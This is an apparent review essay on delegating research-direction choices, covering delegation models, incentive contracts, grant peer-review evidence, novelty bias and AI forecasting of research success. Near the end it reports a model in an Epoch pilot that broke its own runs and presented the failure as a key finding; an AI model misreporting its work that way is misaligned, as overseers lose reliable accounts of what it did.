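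Armstrong and Vickers work out the best set of projects to permit in general. Let v be a project's value to the overseer and u its value to the researcher. The overseer should permit a project if v is at least r(u), a minimum standard that depends on u. A project that just meets the standard should be worth as much to the overseer as what they would expect to get if they banned it and the researcher turned to their next choice. If the overseer cares only about v, the standard starts at zero and rises with u, because the researcher can pick a project they value highly over many projects that are better for the overseer.

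In one example, u is uniform between 0 and 1, v is uniform between −1 and 1, the two are unrelated, and the number of available projects follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The best standard is then

r(u) = μu / (4 + μu)

With four projects available on average, the researcher's dream project (u = 1) must be worth at least 0.5 to the overseer, while a project the researcher barely cares about only has to be better than nothing. With 50 projects available, the minimum for the dream project rises to 0.93. The overseer can be more lenient if the two tend to prefer the same projects.

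The advice changes if the researcher has to work to find projects. The overseer may then do best to permit some slightly harmful projects, because the hope of finding a favourite keeps the researcher looking. If neither side minds waiting, the minimum standard falls as u rises. AI agents that can write five proposals for a few dollars are probably closer to the case where many projects are already available, which calls for strict limits.

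But strict limits are hard to keep. If the overseer has banned A and the researcher reports having nothing else to propose, permitting A looks better than getting nothing. A researcher who expects the overseer to give in will therefore hold B back and wait. Li (2023) shows in *Full Discretion is Inevitable* that if the overseer can't commit to future limits and the researcher is patient enough, the only equilibrium outcome is that the overseer permits everything from the start. "Patient enough" means that the researcher would rather wait one period for a preferred project than accept the next-best one now. For example, a researcher who values B at 80% of A will wait if the delay reduces A's value to them by less than 20%. A funder that writes its limits into a fixed call for proposals can therefore keep them more easily than a manager who can change them in a meeting.

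### What a threshold guarantees

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) compares delegation with an ideal in which the overseer examines all the candidates and picks the best. The researcher looks at n candidates, drawn independently from a distribution the overseer knows, and proposes one. The overseer accepts it if its value clears a threshold.

Some threshold always secures at least half the expected value of the overseer's own search, whatever the researcher's preferences among the candidates. If those preferences are unrelated to the overseer's and both sides' values vary continuously, the guaranteed share rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the overseer can also see how much the researcher would gain, a threshold based on that gain secures a share that approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that each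 bound is tight under its assumptions.

The proof of the 50% guarantee starts with a threshold θ that the best candidate has a 50% chance of exceeding. For each candidate, take the expected amount by which it exceeds θ (counting zero if it doesn't), and let S be the sum of these amounts. The best candidate is then worth at most θ + S on average.

Half the time at least one candidate passes, and the overseer then gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 on average. The overseer also gets at least S/2 on average, because for any given candidate there is at least a 50% chance that none of the others passes, and in that case the researcher has to propose this one if it passes. Delegation is therefore worth at least (θ + S)/2, half of the most the overseer could have expected from searching.

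Suppose there are ten candidates with values uniform between 0 and 1, and the researcher's preferences are unrelated to those values. With no limit, the overseer gets a random candidate, worth 0.50 on average. With a threshold of θ, something passes with probability 1 − θ¹⁰, and the proposal is then worth (1 + θ)/2 on average, so the expected value is

V(θ) = (1 − θ¹⁰) × (1 + θ)/2

This is highest when θ is about 0.725. The last column below shows what happens if the researcher always prefers the candidates the overseer values least.

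| What the overseer accepts | Researcher with unrelated preferences | Researcher with opposed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Any proposal | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Worth at least 0.725 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Worth at least 0.905 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Worth at least 0.933 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Only the best of the ten | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Setting a single threshold recovers most of the value of searching, even when the researcher wants the opposite of what the overseer wants. The proofs of the 63% and 50% guarantees use thresholds of 0.905 and 0.933, respectively. These protect against bad cases but are much too strict here. At 0.933, no option passes half the time, and a researcher whose preferences are unrelated to the overseer's does slightly worse than with no limit.

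The overseer also has to know how many candidates the researcher examined. If the researcher examines only three, the 0.725 threshold yields about 0.53, while a threshold chosen for three would yield 0.66. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how hard the researcher searched matters more than knowing what the researcher stands to gain. The results assume that the researcher would rather propose something acceptable than nothing.

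The worst case for delegation resembles research. Suppose each of ten candidate projects has one chance in a thousand of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1, and the researcher prefers the ordinary ones. An overseer who searched personally would average about 2. If the overseer delegates and accepts any project, the researcher picks an ordinary one worth 1. If the overseer accepts only the rare kind, they get 100 about 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages about 1. When most of the value comes from rare successes that the researcher would rather not pursue, a threshold can't do much better than half of what the overseer would get by searching personally.

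### When the overseer cannot check the value

Both models assume that the overseer can tell what a proposal is worth by inspecting it. Armstrong and Vickers allow the result to be uncertain, but both sides must agree on its expected value. For B, they must agree on whether the chance of success is 10% or 4%. Under delegation, the overseer no longer has to find and compare the candidates, but still has to judge the one proposed.

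Suppose the overseer in the example mistakenly accepts one in five of the candidates below 0.725, and the researcher knows which ones. If the researcher's preferences are unrelated, the average value falls from 0.83 to 0.69. If they are opposed, it falls further, from 0.77 to 0.39, because the researcher looks for the worst candidate the overseer would accept. If the researcher can make every candidate look acceptable, the threshold has no effect.

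An overseer can instead set limits that are easier to check, such as limits on cost, subject or physical risk. These prevent some kinds of harm but do little to ensure that the research is valuable. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people gave AI agents only a broad area, the use of new technology on societal problems, and let them choose the questions. In all five evaluation runs, the agents produced complete papers without research input from people. They stayed within the assigned area but kept returning to a small set of well-documented public data, and the study describes choosing a question whose answer matters as the system's weakest point.

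### Judging people over long periods

If nobody can judge the proposals, the overseer can judge the researcher's results over several years. As with any outcome-based supervision, the results come late and depend partly on luck, but a long record averages out some of the luck, and the overseer no longer has to decide which choice produced which result.

A long record also lets the overseer reward exploration. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) shows this with a two-period model. In each period, a researcher can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or do no real work. The overseer sees only successes and failures.

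Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time, and the new one is equally likely to be a method that succeeds 90% of the time or one that never works. The new method's first trial then has a 45% chance of success. A researcher who uses the conventional method twice expects 1.00 successes. A researcher who tries the new method, keeps it after a success and returns to the conventional method after a failure expects 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 1.13. Trying the new method therefore gives more expected successes over two trials, even though it gives fewer on the first (0.45 against 0.50).

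Paying for an early success would therefore encourage the wrong choice, since the conventional method is more likely to produce one. Two successes in a row are much better evidence of exploration, because they happen 40.5% of the time with the new method and 25% with the conventional method. In Manso's best contract for exploration, an early success earns nothing by itself, two successes earn a large reward, and a success after an early failure earns enough to keep the researcher working. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for early failure. It must then also offer a large reward for two successes, because otherwise the researcher could do nothing and collect the payment for failing.

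A series of short contracts can't reproduce this arrangement, and it will produce no exploration at all if exploring requires enough extra effort from the researcher. The overseer has to promise the later rewards in advance and keep the promise. Threatening to dismiss the researcher after a failure discourages idleness but also makes the conventional method more attractive.

Florian Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand and could try different locations. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended with the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those on ordinary pay for performance. This is good evidence that the timing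 of rewards affects exploration, although the task, unlike most research, took minutes and had a profit everyone could agree on.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from real science comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people rather than projects. It gives them long appointments and a lot of freedom to change direction, and it tolerates early failure. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles and require researchers to specify in advance what they will deliver.

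The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in 1993–95 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. It gave more weight to comparison scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of the appointees, and tracked how each group's output changed. Appointment was associated with a 39% increase in publications and a 96% increase in papers among the most-cited 1%. The appointees also moved into topics that were newer to them.

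The main problem is selection. The institute tries to appoint scientists who are about to do important work, and its reviewers may know things that don't show up in a publication record, such as a promising unpublished result. Suppose some hidden advantage doubles a scientist's later output of top papers, and 60% of the investigators have it but only 20% of the comparison group. That difference alone would produce a 33% gap. The advantage would have to be very large to explain the whole 96% gap, but it could easily explain part of it. The appointments also bring money and prestige, which may increase citations whether or not the scientist explores more.

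Azoulay and colleagues offer one piece of evidence against a pure selection effect. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited earlier work, as we would expect if they were taking more risks. But they published 39% more papers overall, so the proportion of these weaker papers hardly changed. The change in topics seems better evidence of exploration.

Selection is only partly a problem for an overseer deciding whether to copy the institute. If the combination of careful selection and freedom works, the overseer can copy both without knowing how much each contributed. But it would be a mistake to give less carefully selected researchers the same freedom and expect the same results.

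### Track records of AI systems

Developers replace AI models every few months, so a model may be out of use before anyone knows whether its choices were good. Running many copies helps only a little. A thousand copies could choose hundreds of research directions in a day, but the overseer would still have to wait for the results. The copies may also share the same blind spots, in which case their choices provide much less information than the same number of choices by different people.

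An old model's record is useful for assessing a new model only to the extent that judgement carries over between versions. Suppose versions differ in how well they choose, and each version's quality has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the one before. If a new version comes out every four months, a result that takes five years arrives 15 versions after the choice. Even if the overseer then knew exactly how much better than average the original version had been, they should expect the current one to have only about a fifth (0.9¹⁵) of that advantage. If each version is generally better than the last, the old record may also understate how good the current model is.

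An overseer could let one model version choose directions for several years. That would give it a meaningful record, but the overseer would miss any improvement in later versions. The overseer could also judge the developer, whose methods change more slowly than its models. Tests on problems with quick results can compare new versions directly, but they measure skill only on such problems.

Manso's contract is also hard to apply to an AI system, because it promises a reward to a researcher who will still be there to receive it. A developer can use late results to train a successor, but the successor didn't make the choices. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, observe that current AI systems stake no reputations on their claims and that nobody can sanction them as members of a scientific community. The people who built or deployed the system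 can still answer for it, so their track record may be the one that matters.

### Whether people should keep the choice of questions

Heidari and Mohseni go further and argue that people should keep the choice of research questions even if AI systems are more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They propose a two-part test for delegating a research task. First, the scientific community must remain able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must continue to judge which questions matter and what findings mean.

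Under these limits, an AI system may propose questions and even whole research agendas, but a named researcher has to answer for each question pursued, give reasons for endorsing it and have real authority to reject it. A signature alone doesn't show that the researcher's authority was more than formal. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes a similar position on objectives, and adds that affected communities should help set them because priorities determine who benefits from scarce resources.

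One objection is that an AI system that understood human values perfectly could choose better than today's funders, who rarely consult the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni accept the premise but reply that people partly form their values by deliberating about them. They compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from people voting.

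This is a good argument about aims, but it is much weaker when people agree on the aim and disagree about how to reach it. A society may need to deliberate about whether to spend more on malaria or on heart disease. Once it has decided, choosing the compound most likely to work against malaria is mostly a matter of prediction, and voting doesn't make a compound more effective. Heidari and Mohseni cite the choice among thousands of drug candidates as a judgement about what people care about, but most of the choice among candidates for the same disease is probably not such a judgement.

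The strongest reply is therefore that keeping such choices in human hands can lead to worse results. If people keep choosing A where an AI system would correctly have chosen B, each decision loses 1.1 units of value, and in medicine those units may be lives. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that human direction can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. They would let communities delegate many routine choices. In exceptional emergencies, they would suspend the requirement that people understand the research as it happens, but never the requirement that people direct it. A reasonable compromise is for people to decide which results are worth having and what risks are acceptable, and to let an AI system choose how to pursue those results once there is good evidence that it chooses better.

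Even then, an overseer might not want one system to choose for everyone. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that science benefits when many people with different interests set its agenda, and that questions outside a dominant programme become harder to fund and slower to pursue. Its main example is Genesis, a US government programme for AI-driven science in which people set the priorities, so the danger is having too few independent choosers, whether people or machines. Several funders with different limits would reduce this danger, as would several AI systems, provided they don't all favour the same questions.

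## How well people foresee which research will pay off

The four views differ first on how much foresight an overseer needs. An overseer who traces results back to choices can forecast poorly and still learn from what happens. One who draws lots needs only enough judgement to screen out hopeless proposals. But one who approves on reasons has to recognise that B is better than A before anyone has tried either, so the approval is only as good as the overseer's foresight. Most of the evidence on whether people can do this comes from grant review, because funders have scored proposals for decades and kept the scores.

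### What review scores predict

The NIH converts each application's review score into a percentile, where 0 is best, and usually funds applications in order until the money runs out. The largest study of these percentiles covered more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The study compared grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar publication records, careers and institutions. Reviewers therefore seem to learn something from a proposal that they could not learn from the applicant's CV.

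Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH's funding cut-off is seldom more lenient. Within this group, the percentile accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. In pairs of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only about 54% of the time. Even among grants with a percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

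### How both findings can be true

The first study describes averages over many grants, and the second measures how well a score predicts the outcome of a single grant. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point of improvement went with 9.6 more citations on average. Scores in this range had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, which corresponds to 54 citations. But citations varied far more among grants with the same score, with a standard deviation of about 605. Dividing 54 by 605 gives a correlation of about 0.09, and squaring that gives the 1% of variation in citations that scores explain. A funder making thousands of awards therefore gains a fair amount from following the scores, but a reviewer using them to choose between two good proposals does barely better than chance.

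*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels can identify the top 2% and the weak applications, but can't predict outcomes in between. It adds that the top 2% may do well partly because reviewers and readers both favour famous scientists. I think the claim about the middle goes a little too far. Fang and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between neighbouring percentiles from the 3rd onwards, but each percentile contains only about 4,900 grants. The standard error of the difference between two neighbouring percentiles is therefore about 12 citations, so a true difference of 9.6 citations would usually go undetected. Scores may well weakly predict citations across the whole range.

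### The proposals nobody funded

Both analyses cover only funded grants, whose scores fall in a narrow range, as Lindner and Nakamura (2015) point out in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. This makes reviewers look less accurate than they are. If scores and results were both normally distributed and had a correlation of 0.19 across all applications, the correlation among the best-scored fifth would be about 0.09, which is what Fang and colleagues' figures imply. But even a correlation of 0.19 would explain less than 4% of the variation in results.

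About 1% of the grants in the larger study had percentiles worse than 50, and within that group, worse scores went with more citations. Programme staff probably chose these applications because they saw something in them that the panel missed, so the success of these grants is weak evidence of how the thousands of other applications with similar scores would have done.

When temporary US stimulus money let one NIH institute fund 165 grants below its usual cut-off, those grants' citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above it. Wang (2026) describes this result in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* and notes that it doesn't establish that the two groups were equally good. The grants below the cut-off were also smaller and shorter.

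Wang's own study includes outcomes for rejected work, which grant studies almost never do. A large machine-learning conference publishes reviewers' scores for the papers it rejects, and many of these papers later appear elsewhere and collect citations. Wang used 10,625 rejections from 2017 to 2024 to test how the conference should have filled a few extra places. With extra places equal to 10% of the number accepted, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores beat a lottery among all rejected papers by 6.6 percentile points of later citations. With extra places equal to 1%, the advantage was 10.7 points. Reviewers' scores therefore helped predict citations even among rejected papers.

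Wang's study was designed to test the "golden ticket", a rule that lets one reviewer advance a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Such a rule could help because one enthusiast may see what the others have missed. Wang measured lone enthusiasm by the gap between the two highest scores, adjusted for the panel's average. At the 10% budget, choosing papers by this gap did about as well as the lottery and 7.75 points worse than choosing by average score.

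This result is discouraging for lone enthusiasts, but citation percentiles are a poor measure of the rare, enormous successes they are supposed to find. A paper that rises from the 90th percentile to the very top gains only ten points, even if it gets a hundred times as many citations as its neighbours. If golden tickets led to one enormous success and nine failures, the average percentile would be low. Wang acknowledges that the result doesn't cover such extremes. Citations were also unavailable for three in ten of the rejected papers, and judging a finished paper is easier than judging a plan.

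### Expertise and novelty

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016) turned a real grant competition at a medical school into an experiment to find out whether reviewers share systematic errors. They collected 150 short proposals on endocrine disease and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 senior and junior researchers. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

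Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about 1.1 points between the closest and most distant pairings. Ranking the proposals by their closest experts' scores would have moved the average proposal more than 30 places. Scores fell smoothly with closeness, with no sudden drop for proposals that might compete with the evaluator's own work, which counts against self-interest as the explanation. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws in proposals close to their own field.

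The greater severity of reviewers who work close to a proposal's topic would cancel out in the ranking if every proposal had equally close reviewers. But a conventional proposal can go to five specialists, while an unusual one may have to go to outsiders because no specialists exist. An overseer who compares the scores directly will then favour the unusual proposal because its reviewers were less severe.

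Novelty had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Boudreau and colleagues measured it by how many pairs of a proposal's subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for the topic, the applicant's record and several features of the text. Most of the drop was in the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty raised scores.

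This result is less secure than the one about expertise, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The experiment also didn't measure how good the proposals were, so the most novel ones may have deserved their low scores. However, evaluators' scores for novel proposals varied no more than their scores for ordinary ones, even though novel research tends to have more variable results. This suggests the low scores were undeserved, because the evaluators may not have been able to see the chance of a very large success, which is the whole argument for B.

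### What happens to novel papers later

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed citations to just over a million articles from 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, giving more weight to journals from distant fields. Only 11% of papers made any new combination, and they called the top 1% in each field "highly novel".

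After 14 years, citation counts were 15% more dispersed among highly novel papers than among comparable papers with no new combinations. The highly novel papers also had 40% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% in their field, so if an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching that group, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance. These figures cover only published papers. They leave out novel projects that failed before producing one, so they don't show that novel projects are a better choice overall.

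An overseer who judges papers by their early citations would undervalue highly novel work. In the first three years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and the gap kept widening. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show a clear advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with 18% lower impact factors, so an overseer who judges by the journal instead of waiting for citations would make the same mistake sooner.

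Suppose the overseer judges directions after three years, when all of A's value is visible. B is worth 2.0 in the long run, but if less than 45% of that is visible by then, it will appear to be worth less than A's 0.9. Collecting more three-year results would only make the overseer more confident that A is better. A surrogate index could correct for the delay, but the overseer would have to estimate it separately for novel and conventional work.

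A short citation window can also make reviewers look better at prediction than they are. If reviewers undervalue novel work and early citation counts also understate its value, the two will agree, and the agreement will look like foresight. The conference study is exposed to this problem because its main results use two years of citations. The NIH study counted citations up to 2013, so papers from most of its grants had much longer to be cited.

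### Newer evidence on risk

Scientists have complained for years that grant panels punish risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) tested this by examining which grants won renewal across 103,164 cycles of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways: whether a grant's results were extreme, whether they disrupted earlier work, whether the investigator had moved away from past topics, and whether the topic differed from what others in the field were studying.

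| Measure of risk | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth against safest tenth |
|---|---|
| Extreme results | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruptive results | 11.1 points lower |
| Move away from past work | 6.9 points lower |
| Distance from the rest of the field | 4.0 points lower |

Novelty itself was associated with a higher renewal rate, which seems to conflict with the medical-school experiment. However, the two studies measure different things. Applicants for renewal have already won one grant and have results to show, and a novel idea may be much easier to approve once part of it has worked.

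The study is also limited evidence about foresight, because its risk measures come from the first grant's publications, which the renewal panel could see. A panel that drops a researcher because a line of research failed is judging a result badly, but it may not have misjudged that research's prospects beforehand.

Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge that a funder may reasonably want to filter out bad gambles, but they suspect the penalty for risk is too large. Among the grants that won renewal, the riskier ones went on to receive more citations in patents, as we would expect if panels had held them to a higher standard. I find this suggestive but not decisive, because a few spectacular projects could raise the average even if the risky grants that narrowly missed renewal were no better than safe ones.

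In an experiment reported by Gallo and Schmaling (2022) in *Peer review*, the risks described in mock review comments predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than the strengths did. In Switzerland, researchers with a history of novel work were less likely to win funding, but the team that found this wrote in Research Professional News that it had not shown whether the panels were wrong. The recent studies make it more likely that panels mark down risky work, but they do not show how much of the markdown is a mistake.

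Applicants aren't obviously better at judging the risk. Vingre reports that in the Austrian scheme for high-risk ideas, which awards some grants by lottery, a large majority of applicants thought their project might well not succeed as planned. Only about a quarter of funded applicants later said that their project had missed its original objectives. Researchers may have underestimated their chances beforehand or judged their results generously afterwards, but a scheme in which three-quarters of projects meet their aims is not funding many directions like B.

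Random disagreement between reviewers is easier to measure. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Stable differences between harsh and lenient reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so correcting for harshness would help very little. Reviewers picked for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members.

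More reviewers would help with this kind of error. If one reviewer's score has reliability ρ, meaning the share of variation that comes from the applications themselves, the average of k reviewers has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In an earlier study at the Austrian Science Fund, ρ was 0.26. At that value, nine reviewers would be enough to reach 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. But if all nine undervalue B, their average will be too low, however reliable it is.

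### How accurate an approver has to be

An approver needs only modest accuracy to beat picking at random among A, B and C, which earns 1.22 on average. If the approver's mistakes are split evenly between A and C, choosing B more than a third of the time is enough. That threshold falls to 29% if every mistake is A and rises to 37% if every mistake is C.

The weak correlations in the NIH data are weaker evidence of poor judgement than they seem, because luck lowers the correlation even when judgement is good. The expected values of A, B and C have a variance of 0.31, while luck adds an average variance of 12.2 to the results. Even an approver who knew every expected value exactly would explain only 0.31/12.5, or 2.5%, of the variation in results. If an approver's ratings had a correlation of 0.09 with results, as in the NIH's top fifth, their random errors would have a standard deviation of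 about 0.8. That approver would still choose B about 76% of the time and earn about 1.7. This is only an illustration, because NIH grants don't have the payoffs of A, B and C, but it shows how a reviewer whose ratings barely predict the results of single grants could still be well worth consulting.

A consistent bias against B does much more damage. If the same approver put B's chance of success at 2% on average instead of 10%, they would choose B a fifth of the time and earn about 1.07, less than they would by picking at random. To beat random picking, their average estimate would have to be above about 4%.

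The novelty penalty in the medical-school experiment was about one standard deviation of the scores. A penalty of that size here would lower B's average rating from 2.0 to about 1.0. If B deserved none of that penalty, choosing by approval would yield about 1.3, barely more than choosing at random.

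## How well AI models foresee which research will pay off

An overseer whose human reviewers undervalue B could ask an AI model instead. A model can read far more of the literature than any panel, costs little to consult and has no laboratory of its own to defend. It could advise the overseer or, if it predicts well enough, choose the direction itself in the researcher's place. In either role, it has to tell good directions from bad ones without repeating the human reviewers' bias.

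### Predicting which of two ideas will score better

The most direct way to test foresight is to give a forecaster two ideas and ask which will do better when somebody tries them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers and removed the results. They counted the method that had won on more of the paper's benchmarks as the better one. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises related papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training data.

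The trained system picked the winning idea 77% of the time, compared with about 51% for GPT-4.1 without this training. Training GPT-4.1 on explanations it had written itself didn't help (48%), so the improvement came from training on which ideas had won.

Twenty-five researchers in language processing also judged 45 of the pairs. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes apiece on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). If we treat the two results as independent samples, a gap that large would turn up about one time in eight even if the system and the experts were equally good. The best researcher on each topic, picked after the fact, was right 60% of the time. The comparison is therefore better evidence that experts find this task very hard than that the system beats them.

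Even 64% accuracy would be useful. If forecasts and results both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 64.4% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between predicted and actual value, and 77% to about 0.75. If an overseer can fund one idea out of ten, a random pick will be no better than the mean on average. The forecaster's top choice would on average beat the mean by 0.67 standard deviations at the lower accuracy and 1.15 at the higher one, compared with 1.54 for perfect foresight. This calculation works for benchmark scores, which tend to cluster, but it is of little use for directions like B, whose value comes almost entirely from rare successes.

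Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas, half of them from an AI agent. Other researchers had spent about 103 hours each implementing these ideas. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with its own baseline, so the system was predicting only whether the idea would work at all. A forecaster that always picked the baseline would have been right whenever a new idea failed. The models are also old, so these results mainly show that a model can learn some of this skill.

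Small models can learn to forecast research success too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards in language processing and trained models with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. A model saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the winner both times, so random answers would score 25%. Their best model scored 77.1%, while GPT-5, which had no such training, scored 61.1%.

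The 77.1% is weaker evidence of foresight because the training and test ideas came from the same years. On Wen and colleagues' pairs, the best small model scored 67.5%. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, none of the small models reached 50%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. An overseer seeking advice on an untried direction should probably expect accuracy closer to these lower figures.

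### Ratings before and after the work

Most overseers don't have a trained forecaster and rely on people's ratings of written proposals. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested what happens to such ratings once someone carries out the research. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated an AI agent's ideas for new ways of prompting language models above those of human researchers. For the follow-up, 43 researchers each had three months to carry out one randomly assigned idea and write a short paper, without knowing whether the idea came from a person (19 ideas) or the agent (24 ideas). Another 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source, then rated the papers.

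The AI ideas lost their lead, with their average overall score falling from 5.4 to 3.4 on a ten-point scale while the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. With only 43 ideas, the human ideas' final lead could easily be luck, but the difference between the two drops probably isn't. On most measures, the scores before and after were only weakly correlated. The AI ideas that reviewers had initially found most exciting even tended to end up less exciting than the other AI ideas.

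The researchers had changed only details such as datasets, making about three changes per idea, so they had tested more or less what the reviewers had rated. In six AI projects, they used automatic scoring instead of a planned study with human raters, which one reviewer considered a weakness. The gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six projects.

A better explanation is that the two groups of reviewers were answering different questions. Before the work was done, reviewers often wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded, and scored it on that assumption. Those who reviewed the finished work could see that a method barely beat a simple baseline or needed too much computing power. They also noticed missing comparisons that hardly any reviewers of the proposals had mentioned.

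A reviewer who assumes success rates B at 20, its value if it works, instead of its expected value of 2.0. This happens to put B first, but the same reviewer would rank B below a direction with a 1% chance of delivering 30, which has an expected value of 0.3. Human reviewers in grant competitions seem to make the opposite mistake and mark risky work down. The difference may come from what the reviewers think they are being asked, so an overseer should ask for the chance of success and the value of success as separate numbers.

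The first reviewers overrated the AI ideas by about 1.3 points more than the human ones. An overseer comparing proposals from both sources could subtract a correction, but its size would depend on the model and the field. The agent in this study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The people who carried out the AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, against 113 for the human ideas, which may account for part of the drop in their scores. The final scores came from another set of reviews a few months later, so the study measures how well an idea survives its first test rather than what it was eventually worth.

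### AI judges that approve too much

If human ratings of proposals are this unreliable, an overseer might hand the rating to a model. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do the most basic part of that job, spotting studies whose design couldn't answer the research question. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments and removing the results. They then asked twelve models to classify each proposal as high or low in soundness, using the original reviewers' soundness scores as the correct answers.

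On average, the models approved 92% of the good proposals and 74% of the bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, a model's approval raises the chance that a proposal is good from 50% to only 55%.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong. Approval of bad proposals fell to 20%, but approval of good ones fell to 36%. The gap between the two rates shows how well the models can tell good proposals from bad. It was 18 percentage points with the ordinary instructions and 16 with the strict ones, so the strict instructions led to more rejections without improving the models' judgment. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, rejected nearly every proposal.

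The reviewers who supplied the answers had seen the finished papers, so they may have marked down studies for poor results. To check, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

If the overseer uses the judge to rank proposals, leniency towards all of them cancels out, as it does with a human reviewer, but it is dangerous when each approval releases money. The models also differed a lot. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected 65% of the bad proposals and approved 75% of the good ones, far better than the average. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 good proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It could detect gross errors, and newer models may detect subtler ones. But soundness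 is easier to judge than whether research will pay off, and a sound experiment can still waste money.

Models can be poor judges of their own work too. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's jobs and grades them as it would grade an employee. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, the models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported this as a key finding about the models it was testing. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees.

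The agents Kanke tested were also poor at judging their own proposals, since their favourite experiments were no better than the ones they wrote down first. An overseer therefore shouldn't rely on a model to pick the best of its own ideas, and having a second copy of the same model judge them may not help much.

### Choosing the next experiment

Models look far better when they can try something, see the result and try again. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from programming. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a fixed copy of Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code. The eight AI research tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one graphics processor within 120 hours of clock time. The tasks are new and unpublished, so models can't have seen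 solutions.

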